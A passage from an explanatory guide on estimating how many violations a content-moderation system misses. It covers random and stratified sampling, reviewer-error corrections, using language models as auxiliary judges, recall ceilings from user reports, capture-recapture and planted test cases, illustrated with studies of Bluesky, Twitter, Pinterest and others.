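- In the other 14, Hive gave a high score to a concept that no rule uses, such as "general suggestive". The classifier had noticed something, but the software ignored it.

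Bluesky could catch the first group by lowering its thresholds, though it would also wrongly label more posts. The researchers counted any score from 0.55 up to the threshold as a near miss, so Bluesky would have to lower some thresholds a lot. It could catch the second group by adding rules, which may reduce precision less than lowering thresholds would if the new concepts are good signs of a violation.

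The researchers mistakenly treat the 36 posts, 10.7% of the 336, as a lower bound on lost recall. Most of the 336 posts are innocent, so the percentage is closer to a false omission rate, and the sample is unusual because the researchers chose posts that resembled known violations. The search could not find violations unlike those Bluesky had already labelled, so misses may have other causes that it did not reveal.

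### Hate speech on Twitter

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. From all 375 million public tweets posted on 21 September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X), they drew 540,000 to represent eight languages and four countries. Three trained native speakers annotated each tweet using Twitter's own definition of hateful conduct. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

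About 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, or about 225,000 a day across the eight languages. After five months, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone. Some of those had probably disappeared for reasons other than enforcement, such as users deleting their tweets or closing their accounts. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 8.6% of the hateful tweets, and these were the only removals that were certainly its doing.

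The researchers therefore compared hateful tweets with others and, after adjusting for language, author and other characteristics, estimated that hateful tweets were between 0.2 and 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Twitter could evidently remove prohibited material, but it removed few tweets for being hateful.

Tweets that called for violence against a group were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, and those that attracted the most engagement (such as likes and replies) were if anything less likely to. There were too few hateful tweets to rule out a modest effort to prioritise the worst ones. The researchers also found no sign that Twitter had left violent tweets up but shown them to fewer people. Those tweets attracted as much early engagement as comparable ones.

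Twitter's recall may have been higher than 20.4%, because the researchers collected each tweet ten minutes after it was posted and would not have seen anything Twitter removed before then. Bluesky's automated labels usually appear within seconds, and if Twitter's software removed some hateful tweets equally fast, the study would have left out the software's most effective work. Hate speech is also hard to judge, and even the trained annotators agreed only moderately.

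Tonneau and colleagues cite even lower estimates for hate speech. In an earlier study of English tweets from 2020, 3.6% of hateful tweets were gone after a month, and leaked documents suggest that Facebook removed about 5% of hateful content in 2021. Both figures are far below the recall that the companies now report, which is 98.65% for X and 52% for Facebook. The companies' figures cover all types of violation and a later period, so they don't directly contradict the earlier estimates. But the outside researchers started from a sample of everything people had posted, and X probably did not.

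Tonneau and colleagues also tested whether AI could have caught more, using several classifiers and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model released after the tweets were posted. None had both high precision and high recall, though later models may do better. With the best classifier in each language, Twitter would have had to remove the top-scoring 3.2% of tweets to catch about half of the hateful ones, and fewer than one in 20 of the removed tweets would have been hateful. Many of the others were merely rude or quoted hateful language to criticise it.

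The classifiers were more useful for deciding which tweets people should review first. In a simulation, human moderators reviewed tweets in order of a score that combined likely hatefulness with early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this would have prevented about a quarter of all engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% of that engagement would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English alone and 7.9% for all eight languages. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money rather than because of technical limits. But their estimate does not show that Twitter could have reached 80% recall at that price, because the simulated moderators concentrated on the tweets that were spreading fastest and could prevent most of the engagement while leaving a large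 share of the hateful tweets online.

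## How does a random sample of passed items estimate the miss rate?

An organisation that runs its own enforcer has a record of every verdict, so it can draw a random sample from the passes alone. It can count its correct flags separately by checking every flag, or estimate that number from a sample of flags. That leaves only the number of misses unknown.

### From a sample to a recall figure

The auditor draws n passes at random, giving each the same chance of selection. Reviewers judge every one of them against the rule and find m violations. The fraction m/n estimates the false omission rate, and multiplying it by the number of passes estimates the total number of misses:

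Estimated misses = number of passes × m / n

Estimated recall = correct flags / (correct flags + estimated misses)

If reviewers read a random sample of 10,000 of the 994,000 items enforcer A passed and find 43 violations, the estimated number of misses is 994,000 × 43 / 10,000, or about 4,300. Enforcer A also correctly flagged 5,700 violations, so its estimated miss rate is 4,300 / (4,300 + 5,700), or 43%.

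Another random sample might have contained 35 misses or 50. The 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation by using a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For a count of 43, the interval runs from about 31 to 58, which translates into 3,100 to 5,800 misses and a recall of 50% to 65%. Uncertainty about A's precision matters much less, since even an estimate from only 200 flags would have a likely error that changes recall by less than one percentage point either way.

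The accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on how many misses the reviewers find. Wei and colleagues calculate how many items people must read to estimate a rate to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence. Estimating a rate of 1% takes about 9,500 items and a rate of 0.1% takes about 96,000, but both samples would contain roughly 95 violations. By the same formula, estimating enforcer A's false omission rate of 0.43% takes about 22,000 reviews. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many. If the sample is a small share of all passed items, the total number of passes hardly matters, so a platform with a billion passes needs no more reviews than one with a million.

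A recall figure can look far more certain than it is if reviewers found only a few misses. Wei and colleagues estimated what share of personal attacks moderators had removed from six Reddit forums, labelling 400 of the comments still visible in each. In r/legaladvice, they put attacks at 1.5% of visible comments, or six of the 400, and reported a recall of 84%, with a confidence interval from 81% to 86%. But an exact interval for six in 400 runs from about 0.6% to 3.2%, which would put recall anywhere between 70% and 93%. Their calculations imply that this forum needed about 5,000 labelled comments to bring the error down to a fifth. They also had to count every removed comment as an attack, although the forum's moderators remove many comments for being off topic, so the true recall is probably lower.

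### When the sample contains no misses

If reviewers find no misses in the sample, the formula gives zero misses and 100% recall. That estimate isn't trustworthy, but a clean sample does limit how many misses there could plausibly be. If a share p of the passes are misses, the chance that n random passes are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The largest plausible p is the one that makes this chance 5%, and when p is small it is very close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

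Suppose the organisation knows of 5,700 correct flags among its million items, and reviewers find nothing wrong in 1,000 random passes. Up to 0.3% of all passed items, or about 2,980, could still be misses, so recall could be as low as 66%. If reviewers checked only 200 passes and found nothing wrong, which would happen about two times in five with enforcer A, recall could be as low as 28%.

To show that recall is at least 95%, the auditor has to rule out more than 300 misses among the 994,000 passes. That takes about 9,900 reviews without a miss. She needs a sample of about 15,700 if she expects to find one miss, and about 20,900 if she expects two. She should set the sample size and the pass mark beforehand, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if she keeps adding passes to the sample until the result looks good.

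Even a very good enforcer can easily fail this test. One with 99% recall would have about 58 misses, and a sample of 9,900 passes would include at least one of them more than 40% of the time. An organisation that wants to demonstrate high recall therefore has to plan for more reviews than the minimum. The same calculation applies when lawyers sample discarded documents, which they call an elusion test.

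### Stratified sampling

Most randomly sampled passes are obviously innocent, so it makes sense to review more passes where misses are likely. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the passes into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. She can review a much larger share of one group than of another, provided she corrects for the difference when estimating the miss rate.

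Suppose enforcer A gave 20,000 of its passes a fairly high score, just below its threshold, and these contain 3,000 of the 4,300 misses. The other 974,000 passes have low scores and contain 1,300 misses. The auditor can do 2,000 reviews and splits them equally between the two groups. Each high-scoring pass she reviews then represents 20 passes, and each low-scoring one represents 974. If she finds 150 misses in the first group and one in the second, she estimates 150 × 20 + 1 × 974 = 3,974 misses. If she ignored these weights of 20 and 974 and scaled up the 151 misses as though they came from a simple random sample, she would get about 75,000.

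The table compares three ways to allocate the 2,000 reviews. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true number of misses.

| | High-scoring passes reviewed | Low-scoring passes reviewed | Misses found, on average | Standard error of total misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 40 | 1,960 | 9 | 1,460 |
| Equal split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 151 | 1,150 |
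| Best split | 334 | 1,666 | 52 | 955 |

The best split sends five-sixths of the reviews to the low-scoring passes because that group is so large, even though misses are more than 100 times as common among the high-scoring passes. With an equal split of 1,000 reviews per group, the auditor can estimate the number of high-scoring misses to within a few hundred, but each low-scoring miss she finds adds 974 to her estimated total. About a quarter of the time, she would find no low-scoring misses and estimate a total of roughly 3,000. The equal split measures recall less well, but it is better for collecting examples to retrain the enforcer because it finds nearly three times as many misses.

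The best number of reviews for a group is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its verdicts, which is √(p(1 − p)) when a share p are misses. This product is about 7,100 for the high-scoring group and about 35,600 for the low-scoring group. A simple random sample would need about 4,700 reviews to match the accuracy of the best split with 2,000.

The auditor doesn't know p in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend reviewing a small pilot sample from each group and using the results to allocate the remaining reviews. When misses are rare, a pilot of 50 low-scoring passes would usually contain none. An auditor who used only those results would calculate a standard deviation of zero and allocate no more reviews to that group. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary violation and one imaginary non-violation to each group's pilot results. In the running example,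 this would typically allocate about 1,900 of the 2,000 reviews to the low-scoring group. That is more than the ideal number, but the standard error would still be only about 1,080.

In the simulation on CivilComments, a language model trained to recognise toxic comments sorted the comments into groups, and the best design needed about half as many labels as a simple random sample. For the Reddit forums, the calculated reduction in labels was 15% to 42%, even though the model was trained on a different forum. A poor model makes the estimate less accurate but does not bias it, because people still judge every sampled item.

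Pinterest applies the same idea without dividing posts into groups, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Each day, the company samples posts with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from its safety models. It adds a small constant to the score so that every post has some chance of selection, then weights each sampled post by the inverse of that probability. Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

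Sampling too heavily from high-scoring posts makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that weighting the sample by risk score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score. When they weighted by the fourth power of the score, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as when they weighted by the score itself. It was wider because a few low-scoring posts had very large weights in each estimate and dominated the result.

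### Misses that the enforcer is sure about

Passed items that have no chance of selection can't contribute to the estimate, however many of the others people read. A moderation team that reviews only borderline passes, with scores just below the threshold, would therefore overlook any misses among the rest. In the running example, the team could read all 20,000 high-scoring passes, find 3,000 misses and report a recall of 66%. It would report the same 66% if the low-scoring passes held 13,000 misses instead of 1,300, but the true recall would then be 26%.

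*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* examined 36 misses. Fourteen had no score close to any threshold in Bluesky's rules, so a review of borderline posts would not have found them.

An auditor who sorts passed items into groups before sampling should not rely solely on the score of the enforcer she is auditing. If the enforcer does not recognise a coded insult, it gives posts containing the insult a low score, which puts them in a group with hundreds of thousands of innocent posts. The estimate remains unbiased as long as she samples that group at random, but it is least precise for the violations that the enforcer is worst at detecting.

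User reports, the age of the account or the score of a classifier from another supplier can help to locate the low-scoring misses. Suppose users have reported 10,000 of the low-scoring passes, and these include 800 of the 1,300 low-scoring misses. If the auditor makes the reported passes a third group and splits her 2,000 reviews to minimize the standard error, it falls from 955 to about 710. She still has to sample the passes that nobody reported. Comparing the miss rate between groups of people takes many more reviews, because the sample must include enough misses from each group.

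### When reviewers wrongly condemn innocent passes

The estimate so far assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they wrongly condemned just 1% of innocent passes, then in a random sample of 1,000 they would find the four or so real misses and add about ten false ones. Scaled up to all of A's passes, this gives 14,200 misses, so the auditor would report a recall of 29% instead of the true 57%. Such a small error rate has this large an effect because innocent items outnumber misses by about 230 to 1 among A's passes.

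An error rate of 1% may be optimistic. Dobi and colleagues compared single human reviews with the majority verdict of three people on expert-labelled test items. The majority's false-positive rate was 1.9 percentage points lower in one policy area and 1.3 points lower in another, so single reviewers must have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% and 1.3% of the innocent items, respectively. But those items were probably harder to judge than randomly sampled passes.

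If the auditor knows how often reviewers make each kind of mistake, she can correct the result with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Write f for the share of innocent passes that reviewers wrongly condemn, and r for the share of real violations that they recognise:

Corrected rate = (observed rate − f) / (r − f)

With f at 1% and r at 90%, reviewers would condemn about 1.385% of A's passes. Subtracting 1% and dividing by 0.89 gives 0.43%, A's actual false omission rate.

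When violations are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in f, because it subtracts one small number from another only slightly larger. With the same observed rate, the auditor would estimate recall at 47% if she believed f was 0.8%, and at 73% if she believed it was 1.2%. To know f to within 0.2 percentage points, she would need to test the reviewers on about 9,500 items known to be innocent. Dobi and colleagues therefore size their validation samples by the number of innocent items.

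A smaller test set can leave f almost unknown. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model that compared points made in reviews of scientific papers. The model had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, or 3.2%, but with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 9%. The researchers set the corrected figure to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%, since the formula would otherwise give a negative number. Observed rates in an audit of passes are often about that low, and a zero produced this way would not be evidence that the enforcer missed nothing. The formula also assumes the same error rates for all items, so its estimate can be wrong if random passes are easier to judge than the test items.

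Having a more careful reviewer recheck every apparent miss is usually simpler. The sample of 1,000 contains only about 14, so the recheck takes little work and would remove most of the false ones. It would not find real violations that the first reviewer overlooked. To estimate those, someone must also recheck a random sample of the items that the first reviewer cleared.

Neither rechecking nor the correction helps if everyone misreads the rule in the same way. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, a confidence interval covers only sampling variation, so a larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

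### How a second model can stretch human reviews

A language model could label all 994,000 passes for much less than people would charge. Suppose a second model recognises 80% of enforcer A's misses and wrongly labels 0.5% of its innocent passes as misses. It would label about 8,390 passes as misses, of which 3,440 would be real misses and 4,950 would be innocent. An auditor who counted all of them as misses would put recall at 40%.

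Prediction-powered inference combines the model's verdicts with a smaller number of human ones. People review a random sample of the passes that the model has labelled, and the auditor uses the disagreements to correct the model's total. Counting each verdict as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise:

Estimated share of misses = model's average over all passes + average of (human verdict − model verdict) over the reviewed sample

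In the example, the model condemns 0.84% of all passes. If people review 2,000 of those passes and find 9 misses, and the model condemned 17 of the same 2,000, the correction is (9 − 17)/2,000, or −0.4 percentage points. This lowers the estimate to 0.44%, or about 4,400 misses. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) explain in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this estimate is unbiased however poor the model is, because the human-reviewed sample measures the model's bias and the formula removes it.

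An unbiased estimate can still be less accurate than one based on the human reviews alone. The next table applies the standard large-sample formulas to the example, with 2,000 human reviews in each row.

| Use of the second model | Standard error of total misses |
|---|---|
| None (simple random sample) | 1,460 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction of its verdicts | 2,100 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1,700 |
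| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 1,200 |
| Stratified sampling by its verdicts, best split | 740 |

Plain prediction-powered inference is less accurate here than using the human reviews alone, because the model's false alarms add more noise than its correct verdicts remove. The tuned version multiplies the model's contribution by a factor chosen to minimise the error, about 0.41 in this case. With the best factor, the estimate is never less accurate than one from the human reviews alone, at least in large samples.

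Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples even plain prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the Rogan-Gladen correction. They also tested the methods on people's preferences between chatbot answers, using 10% of the human verdicts to correct a language model's. The Rogan-Gladen confidence intervals were roughly three times as wide as the tuned method's. In some cases, intervals based on the model's uncorrected verdicts missed the true value in all 1,000 random splits of the data. However, preferences between chatbots divide fairly evenly, so these results don't show how well the methods work when only one item in 230 is a violation.

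When misses are rare, the share of human reviews that the tuned method saves is about equal to the second model's recall multiplied by its precision, both measured among the passes. In the example, that is 80% × 41%, or about a third. Dorner and colleagues prove a more general limit that if the judging model is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no unbiased method can save more than half of the human labels. This limit applies to the second model in the example because it wrongly flags more correct passes than it finds misses, which makes it less accurate on the passes than enforcer A was.

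The limit applies when people label a simple random sample. The auditor can avoid it by using the second model to choose what people review, as in the last row of the table. If they review about 250 of the passed items that the model flagged and 1,750 of the rest, her estimate is as precise as one from a simple random sample of about 7,700. An organisation that wants to measure recall with a second model should probably start with this method, because it requires no assumptions about the model's errors.

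### A second model with the same blind spots

The savings disappear if the second model misses the same items as the enforcer. In the earlier example of slurs and coded phrases, a second model trained on enforcer A's confirmed flags would find the 400 misses that contain slurs but none of the 3,900 that contain coded phrases. An auditor who trusted it would report a recall of 93%.

If people also review 2,000 random passes, they will find about eight posts with coded phrases that both models passed, and prediction-powered inference uses them to correct the estimate. The result is again unbiased, but the second model reduces the number of human reviews needed by only about 9%. Without the human reviews, the auditor can't discover the problem. The share of passes that the second model marks as violations depends on the true share of misses and on both of that model's error rates, and she can't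 work out three unknowns from one number.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that rank texts by comparing them in pairs. The comparisons alone cannot show whether a model favors a text for its quality or for some other trait, such as length, but an auditor can test for such a bias with a few trusted labels. Among fifteen models, the preference for length was strong in cheap ones and absent in the most capable ones. An auditor should therefore test the model she uses for a known bias instead of assuming that the bias is present or absent.

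High overall agreement with people is not an adequate test of a judge. Dorner and colleagues show that when a judge agrees with the reference verdicts on 99% of items, its average verdict can still be off by one percentage point, more than twice the false omission rate of enforcer A.

### Measuring prevalence with language models at Pinterest

Pinterest already uses language models to label random samples on a large scale. Its engineers described the system in a 2025 blog post and in a paper by Dobi and colleagues, who report that it has run daily for more than a year. The system measures prevalence by views, so the company's enforcer has passed most of the sampled posts.

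At Pinterest, a language model labels between 10,000 and 100,000 sampled posts a day in each of three policy areas. The company says this costs about 95% less than human review, which it could afford only monthly or quarterly. With these samples, it can usually detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next. It uses the labels only for measurement, not to remove posts.

Wei and colleagues argued in 2024 that an unbiased figure for legal reporting requires human verdicts. Pinterest instead relies on the model's verdicts and has people check them. Before measuring a policy area, it compares the model's verdicts with the majority verdict of three people. People then regularly label a random part of the daily sample, drawn by the same weighted method, so Pinterest measures the model's errors on the posts that count most towards prevalence.

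The model's false positives are the main danger. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent content, measured prevalence will be 90% too high, even though the model also misses a tenth of the violations. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's bias approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. Up to about one in ten measured violations may therefore be false before Pinterest corrects the figure.

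A change of model could also be mistaken for a change in what users see. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 18 percentage points more of the violations in the expert-labelled test set than Claude Opus 4.6 did, and its false-positive rate was 6 points higher. If Pinterest switched from Claude to Gemini without adjusting its instructions, measured prevalence would probably jump. The company uses fixed model versions where it can and tests each update before use. When measured prevalence rises suddenly, it relabels the same posts and sends those with the most influence on the estimate to experts.

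Pinterest could use the same samples to estimate recall. It records each sampled post's chance of selection, so it can estimate how many violating posts are still up as well as their share of views. It also knows how many posts it has removed. The estimate would be noisy because posts with few views rarely enter the sample. Pinterest keeps its absolute prevalence levels confidential, and the recall it reported under the new EU rules seems to come from a very different set of items.

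## What can user reports and appeals prove about misses?

An organisation that receives few complaints about missed violations may still miss many, because users don't report every miss. Suppose users report 430 of enforcer A's 4,300 misses, and reviewers confirm and remove all 430. If the platform counts only these misses, it will calculate its recall as 5,700 / 6,130, or 93%, when the true figure is 57%. If it then moved the report button to a menu where fewer people find it, and confirmed reports fell to 215, its calculated recall would rise to 96% with no improvement in the enforcer.

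The platform could try to estimate the total number of misses, including those nobody reported. If users report one miss in ten, 430 confirmed reports imply 4,300 misses. If they report half, the total is 860. But the reports alone don't show what share of misses users report, so the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that the reported misses represent the rest.

An upper bound on recall doesn't require representative reports. The enforcer passed 430 different posts that reviewers later found to be violations, so there are at least 430 misses and recall is at most 93%. This holds no matter who reports posts or why, as long as the reviewers judge them correctly. Unrepresentative reporting can leave the bound far above the true recall, as it does here, but can't push it below.

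### The recall ceiling

Agarwal and colleagues develop the argument formally. Write T for the number of correct removals by the platform's automated systems, and C for the number of items that those systems passed and the platform later removed after a confirmed report. Each item in C is a known miss, so:

Recall ≤ T / (T + C)

In one illustration, a platform has made 1,000,000 removals and corrected another 140,000 misses after user reports. Its recall can be at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%.

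This calculation treats every removal as correct, which favours the platform. The ceiling rises with T, so a safe ceiling requires the largest value that T could plausibly have. Using an audit's best estimate of precision can set the ceiling too low. Suppose a platform made 100 removals, all correct, and five corrections, but a sample of the removals suggested 95% precision. Using 95 for T would give a ceiling of 95.0%, when the true recall could be 95.2%. The upper end of the audit's confidence interval is a better choice, though it makes little difference when precision is high. In the illustration, it lowers the ceiling from 87.7% to 87.6%.

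A platform with 95% recall has five misses for every 95 correct removals, a ratio of about 5.3%. If precision is near 1 and confirmed misses exceed 5.3% of removals, recall is therefore below 95%. In the illustration, about 52,600 corrections would show this, or 38% of the eventual 140,000. The platform need not wait for late reports, because an incomplete count is still a valid minimum.

The check works best on enforcers with very low recall. Users would have to report only about 7% of enforcer A's misses to refute a claim of 95% recall. If the true recall were 90%, they would have to report 47% of the misses, which is a lot to expect for most kinds of violation.

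### What can make the ceiling too low

Some corrections are not real misses. A reviewer may wrongly remove a reported post, or the rule may have changed since the enforcer passed it. The person who reported it may also have supplied evidence that the enforcer did not have. Agarwal and colleagues write δ for the largest share of corrections that could be of this sort, and count only the remainder:

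Recall ≤ T / (T + (1 − δ)C)

With δ at 20%, the ceiling in the illustration rises from 87.7% to 89.9%. A platform can measure δ by having reviewers rejudge a random sample of corrections without knowing the earlier outcome. It can also calculate how large δ would have to be to change the conclusion. Here, 62% of the corrections would have to be spurious before 95% recall became possible, so the platform could act on the result without measuring δ precisely.

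The platform must count each post once, however many people report it. It must also compare corrections with removals made under the same rule, for items from the same period. If reviewers cleared a backlog of old reports in March and the platform compared all those corrections with March's removals, the ceiling would be too low.

Leaving out removals is a more serious danger. Large platforms usually have several automated systems that remove violations, including some that act on whole accounts. Suppose the 1,000,000 removals came from a system that checks individual posts, and account suspensions took down another 2,000,000 violating posts under the same rule. The platform's recall could then be as high as 3,000,000 / 3,140,000, or 95.5%, and the 87.7% ceiling would be too low. The platform has to list every system that removes violations of the rule before it can use the formula.

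Agarwal and colleagues present only theory. They describe a protocol for testing the method on a platform's records but have not carried it out, so it is unclear whether a large platform could match its corrections and removals well enough, or whether its users report enough misses for the ceiling to be useful.

### Why a high ceiling proves nothing

If the ceiling stays above 95%, the platform may have excellent recall, or its users may report very little. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to describe such a result as "no contradiction detected", and to decide beforehand when a check is too weak to count.

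The platform also controls much of what goes into the count. It can raise the ceiling without catching any more violations, by making posts harder to report or by rejecting more reports. Reviewers may even do this by accident if they misread a rule in the same way as the enforcer, because they will then reject valid reports of the violations it misses. A fall in confirmed reports therefore needs an explanation before anyone takes it as evidence that the enforcer is missing fewer violations.

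### Why the target has to come first

Showing that a platform has failed requires a standard other than the platform's own audit. In the earlier example, a random sample of 10,000 passes put enforcer A's misses between 3,100 and 5,800. Users can't report more real misses than there are, so if confirmed reports exceeded 5,800, either the interval would be wrong or the records would be faulty. A worse enforcer would not by itself produce this result, because a sound sample would contain more misses and the upper limit would rise with them. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if the records are sound, confirmed reports exceed the upper limit no more often than the interval fails to contain the true number of misses, however poor the enforcer is.

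Agarwal and colleagues therefore want platforms to set a recall target in advance, independently of their complaint records. European Union rules require large platforms to report recall after the fact and explain how they calculated it, but do not require them to declare a target beforehand. The paper examines only the EU's rules, which Agarwal and colleagues consider the most developed. They propose that platforms publish targets for defined slices, along with the number of confirmed misses. They concede that a platform would be tempted to choose a target low enough to meet easily, and suggest requiring it to publish the target it uses internally.

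The number of confirmed misses would be worth publishing even without a target. If a platform's known misses equalled 10% of its removals, its recall could be at most 91%. A reported recall of 98% would then have to be wrong or cover a different set of items, although the true recall would still be unknown.

### Appeals reveal wrongful flags

A successful appeal against a removal identifies a wrongful flag. When the enforcer misses a violation, there is no removal to appeal. If a platform also lets people challenge its refusal to act on a report, a successful challenge reveals a miss and should be counted with the confirmed reports.

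Successful appeals set an upper limit on precision, just as confirmed reports set one on recall. If a platform reverses 47,000 of 1,000,000 removals, its precision is at most 95.3%, which would show that it missed a target of 97%. The reversals also reduce the largest possible number of correct removals to 953,000, but this lowers the recall ceiling in the illustration only from 87.7% to 87.2%.

Appeals can still be plentiful. According to European Commission figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. A company that looked only at its appeals would have much evidence about its errors and might not notice that almost none of it concerned misses.

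### Using reported misses to test a new enforcer

An organisation can also use confirmed reports as test cases for a proposed replacement enforcer. These cases can't measure the current enforcer's recall, because it missed all of them.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested AI code reviewers on security flaws that Airbnb had confirmed and fixed. Some of the flaws came from outsiders whom Airbnb pays to report them, and others from hired security testers or its own engineers. The researchers gave the AI reviewers the code as it stood before each fix. The best model found 69% of the flaws in 49 such tests (confidence interval 56% to 81%). In 40 tests on the code changes that had introduced flaws, the best model found 57% (interval 42% to 72%), after the researchers had improved its instructions.

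These figures measure recall only on flaws that somebody had already found. Flaws in authorisation (the rules on who may do what) were heavily over-represented because of how people had searched, and the researchers had to use judgement to choose the mix for the tests. No mix could include a kind of flaw that nobody had ever reported. Recall on all flaws could therefore be higher or lower than these figures.

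### Estimating the total from two searches

Capture-recapture estimates how many misses remain after two separate searches. Biologists developed it to count animals. To count fish, for example, they catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose users report 430 of enforcer A's misses, a team of specialists finds 1,000 by its own methods, and 100 misses are on both lists. The specialists found 100 of the 430 reported misses, or 23%. If they were equally likely to find the unreported ones, their 1,000 are 23% of the total:

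Estimated total = (found by first search × found by second search) / found by both

This gives 430 × 1,000 / 100, or 4,300 misses. The two searches found 1,330 different ones between them, so about 2,970 remain.

*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) applies the idea to people who screen research papers. For one medical review, the first reader found 177 relevant papers and the second found 265, with 171 in common. The simple formula gives about three relevant papers that both readers missed, and a refined version that Webster and Kemp derive gives about four. They warn that the method fails worst when some items are much harder to find than others, because both searchers can miss nearly all the hard ones and still have lists that overlap almost completely.

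Enforcer A's misses are of this kind, since 400 contain well-known slurs and 3,900 use coded phrases. Suppose users report half of the posts with slurs but only 5% of those with coded phrases, and specialists, working separately, find the same proportions. Each group finds 395 misses, and about 110 are found by both. The formula then gives roughly 1,420 misses, a third of the true number, and the platform would estimate its recall at 80%.

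### How dependence between the searches biases the total

The formula requires the two searches to be independent, meaning that a miss found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other. When both tend to find the same items, as with the slurs, the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too low. The estimate is too high if items found by one search are less likely to be found by the other, as would happen if the platform deleted reported posts before the specialists began to look.

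Passing cases from one search to the other also creates dependence. If moderators forward user reports to the specialists, the forwarded posts appear on both lists though they were found only once. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call such cases "precaptured". They examined an attempt to count people in England with serious opiate or crack cocaine problems, using lists from drug treatment, arrests and probation, although police and probation services refer some people to treatment. The lists named 192,551 people, and four statistical models that fitted the overlaps perfectly gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000.

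*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease-counting studies, recommends using at least three sources so that researchers can assess the dependence between them. The English study had three, but researchers still could not tell from the data which of the four models was right.

Two AI systems are unlikely to search independently. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had AI models look for bugs in 20 software projects and compared the results with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Within the same type of bug, repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. Anyone who applied capture-recapture to two such runs would probably conclude that few bugs remained, even though no configuration the researchers tested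 found more than 21% of the bugs the maintainers later fixed.

A random sample solves much of the problem. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) shows that two searches are independent if one is a simple random sample drawn without regard to the other, no matter how unrepresentative the other is. A platform would draw the sample from everything the enforcer passed, including posts the platform later removed because of reports.

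An audit would also do better not to rely on the overlap between its sample and the user reports. A random sample of 10,000 of enforcer A's passes would contain about 43 misses, of which users had reported only about four. If the sample happened to contain three or six reported misses, the formula would give a total of about 6,200 or 3,100 misses. Doerfler and colleagues instead count the reported misses in full and use the sample only to estimate the unreported ones. With 430 reported misses and 39 unreported ones in the sample, this gives 430 + 3,880, or about 4,300. However, when users report a tenth of the misses, the standard error is only about 5% lower than it would be from the sample alone.

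Agarwal and colleagues reject capture-recapture for moderation even when one of the searches is a random audit. They argue that when content is wrongly removed, an obvious mistake is more likely both to be appealed and to be recognised by an auditor. Doerfler and colleagues avoid this objection by assuming that everyone in the sample receives a correct verdict. Random selection ensures that the sample includes subtle violations in proportion to how often they occur, but if the reviewers overlook the same coded phrases as the users, the estimate will still be too low.

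## How do planted violations measure the catch rate, and what if the enforcer recognises them?

An organisation can also create violations, plant them among real items and count how many the enforcer flags. Auditors call these planted violations seeded test cases, or seeds. Nobody has to search for the seeds the enforcer missed, because the organisation knows where it planted them.

Seeds save the most time when items are long. The lawyer in the earlier example had to read for about 200 hours to find each missed breach in her company's supplier contracts. If she instead spent half an hour writing a forbidden clause into each of 100 old contracts, she could estimate the enforcer's catch rate after 50 hours of work. She should count a seed as caught only if the enforcer flagged the planted clause, since it might flag the contract for some other reason.

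Planted violations are also useful when real ones are so rare that a random sample would almost certainly contain none, as with bombs in hand luggage. An organisation can plant them before a new rule takes effect, when there are no real violations to sample.

A canary is a seed that the organisation submits repeatedly, perhaps every night, to find out whether the enforcer has changed. If an enforcer has flagged the same padded expense claim every night for six months and then passes it, something has changed, such as the threshold or the language model version. Engineers can then look for the cause before many real padded claims get through. A canary can be much easier to catch than a typical violation, because the organisation uses it only to check whether the verdict has changed.

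### From planted cases to a total

If an enforcer flags 57 of 100 seeds, its estimated catch rate is 57%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 47% to 67%. Halving the interval's width would take about 400 seeds. In the running example, a random sample of 10,000 passes put enforcer A's recall between 50% and 65%. The 100 seeds give a somewhat less precise estimate for far less work, provided they are as hard to catch as real violations.

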